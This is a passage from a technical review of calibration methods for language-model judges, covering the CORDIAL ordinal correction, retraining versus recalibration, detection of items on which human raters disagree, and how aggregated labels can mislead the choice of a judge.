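The method uses the distribution of the judge's votes but is calibrated to a single label per pair. For translations, that label is the majority of six human ratings. The researchers could have tested whether the method can predict how people divide by fitting the same three parameters to the six individual ratings. The rival methods used no labels, except for a version that put the labelled pairs in the prompt, so the results do not show whether this function is better than other fitted corrections.

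### A small correction for ordered ratings

A judge that grades on a scale may consistently be too harsh or too generous, which a temperature cannot correct. A Dirichlet map can, but it needs 30 parameters for five ratings. Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026), in *CORDIAL*, propose a correction with five. It first softens the model's token probabilities with a temperature to get a distribution $q$, and then computes

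$$\hat p(z) = \rho \sum_{y} q(y)\, G(z \mid sy+d) + (1-\rho)\,\pi(z)$$

Here $G(z \mid c)$ is a bell-shaped set of probabilities centred on $c$, proportional to $e^{-\kappa(z-c)^2}$, and $\pi$ contains the overall frequencies of the ratings. Besides the temperature, the parameters are:

- the offset $d$, which moves every rating up or down;
- the gain $s$, which stretches or compresses the scale;
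- the concentration $\kappa$, which sets how narrow the bell is;
- the strength $\rho$, which sets how much the result depends on the model instead of on the overall frequencies.

For example, suppose a model puts all its probability on three stars, but people's ratings of such texts tend to be half a star higher. With $d=0.5$, $s=\kappa=1$ and $\rho=1$, the correction gives about 44% each to three and four stars, 6% each to two and five, and almost nothing to one.

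Wang and colleagues tested the method on Amazon reviews with star ratings and on video transcripts with seven levels of sentiment. Before correction, their models gave the rating they chose an average probability of 92–96%, but the main one, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, chose the right rating for only 66–75% of reviews and 32% of transcripts. The table shows the Qwen model's cross-entropy on new texts after each correction was fitted to 20 or 200 labels.

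| Correction | Music reviews, 20 labels | 200 labels | Transcripts, 20 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.339 | 1.339 | 5.806 | 5.806 |
| Temperature | 0.693 | 0.544 | 1.682 | 1.662 |
| Dirichlet map | 0.982 | 0.449 | 2.020 | 1.221 |
| Combination of three simpler corrections | 0.519 | 0.426 | 1.383 | 1.183 |
| CORDIAL | 0.473 | 0.420 | 1.330 | 1.172 |

Across four models and four datasets, CORDIAL had the lowest cross-entropy in 76 of 80 settings with 5 to 100 labels. It averages several versions of the five-parameter formula with three simpler corrections, and those three alone provide most of the improvement over temperature scaling. Putting the same labels in the prompt as examples gave similar accuracy, but a cross-entropy 2.3 to 3.3 times as high.

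More flexible corrections outperform CORDIAL when there are many labels. With $n$ labels, each fitted parameter adds about $1/(2n)$ to the expected cross-entropy, so the 25 extra parameters of a Dirichlet map add about 0.125 with 100 labels. On music reviews, the map's best achievable cross-entropy is about 0.018 lower than CORDIAL's, so the two should perform equally well at about 700 labels. The map was clearly better from 1,000 labels.

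These experiments also used one label per text. For the reviews, the label is the reviewer's own star rating, so the correction is fitted to how reviewers rate their own experiences, not to how readers disagree about a text. For the transcripts, it is a rounded average, which hides disagreement. The formula is also limited for divisive texts, because if the model puts nearly all its probability on one rating, the bell has a single peak and only the overall frequencies could add a second.

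### Comparisons of retraining and recalibration

None of the four studies with detailed results applied the same correction to both a judge trained on majority labels and one trained on human label distributions. Li and colleagues compared retraining with temperature scaling, but they used simulated votes and did not recalibrate the retrained judges. They also do not say whether they fitted the temperature to vote shares or to majority labels, a choice that matters a lot for small classifiers. Neither Dadkhahi and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues retrained their models.

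Yaldiz and colleagues did apply the same corrections to two trained models, though they measured confidence against a single correct answer. One model was trained with ordinary RLVR and the other with a modified version that pushes the answer's probabilities towards an even split whenever the answer is wrong. On the safety prompts, the modified training lowered ECE by an average of 3.7 percentage points before any correction and 1.3 points after isotonic regression. Across two corrections, two datasets and three model sizes, the modified training remained better in 9 of 12 cases. Here too, recalibration removed much, but not all, of the advantage of better training.

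*Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains judges to minimise the KL divergence from human rating distributions. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) leaves a judge's parameters unchanged and learns small corrections to its hidden states, the internal values from which it computes its output. It covers 14 sets of ratings and four judges, and aims to predict how people will divide on new items that nobody has rated. Because hidden states contain more information than the final probabilities, this approach could distinguish items that a correction to those probabilities must treat alike. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial judges do not have.

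### Recognising what divides people

Recent studies disagree about how well language models recognise contested items. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) concludes that they reproduce people's emotion labels but not the uncertainty behind them, and cites earlier work in which models struggled to predict disagreement on several tasks. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each turn of a conversation. An LLM judge's agreement with the most common rating was 0.38 when three or four people had chosen it and 0.34 when only two had. That drop is weak evidence of a failure, because which rating comes first with only two votes out of five depends heavily on chance, and even a perfect judge would match it less often.

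Other results are more encouraging. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models on texts that several people had classified. The models disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided the human annotators, and most were also more sensitive to small changes in the prompt on those texts. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), whose models include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, found that models were less certain about legal questions on which annotators agreed less. When a model and an annotator differed, the model had usually answered "hard to say" while the annotator had picked a side.

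Both sets of findings can be true, because a model can be less certain about contested items than about clear ones and still state the wrong percentages for both. A correction can reduce this kind of error. Disagreement between several models or prompts may therefore help users who can't retrain a model to identify contested items, much as ensembles of small classifiers detected contested texts better than a single classifier did.

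### Choosing the wrong judge

Aggregated labels can also mislead developers choosing a judge. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on tasks such as rating summaries of code. It warns that when raters disagree, a judge compared with an aggregated label will often appear to match or surpass people. This warning applies to a result from Dadkhahi and colleagues, whose judge predicted the majority label of the other raters better than seven of eight individual translation raters did. A judge that always gave the majority label would do at least as well, but its answers would not show where people disagree.

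Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that even the full distribution of votes leaves out information, because annotators usually have to pick one answer even when they find several reasonable. Suppose 30% of annotators label a comment toxic, and 30% of the others would also accept that label. Then 51% consider "toxic" reasonable, and a platform that removes comments at 50% would remove this one. The researchers prove that it is impossible to work out this share from single-choice votes unless the instructions explain what to choose when several answers seem reasonable.

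Researchers compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. When they ranked the models on toxicity by agreement with people's single choices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Mistral Small seventh. When they counted every answer that people might find reasonable, Mistral Small came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched human decisions about what to remove 30% less well. No one had asked the annotators which answers they found reasonable, so the researchers simulated this over a range of assumptions. The 30% therefore shows how much worse a judge chosen by single-choice agreement can be, but not how often this happens.

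Among the measures that need only single-choice votes, KL divergence from the human label distribution usually selected better judges than agreement with the majority label did. It came close to Guerdan and colleagues' own measure as long as no more than about 20–30% of the annotators who rejected a label in a single-choice vote would have accepted it if they could choose more than one. For tasks where the share is higher, they recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option or asking annotators to mark every reasonable answer. If a developer already has single-choice votes, collecting both single-choice and mark-all-reasonable ratings for about 100 items worked almost as well in their simulations.
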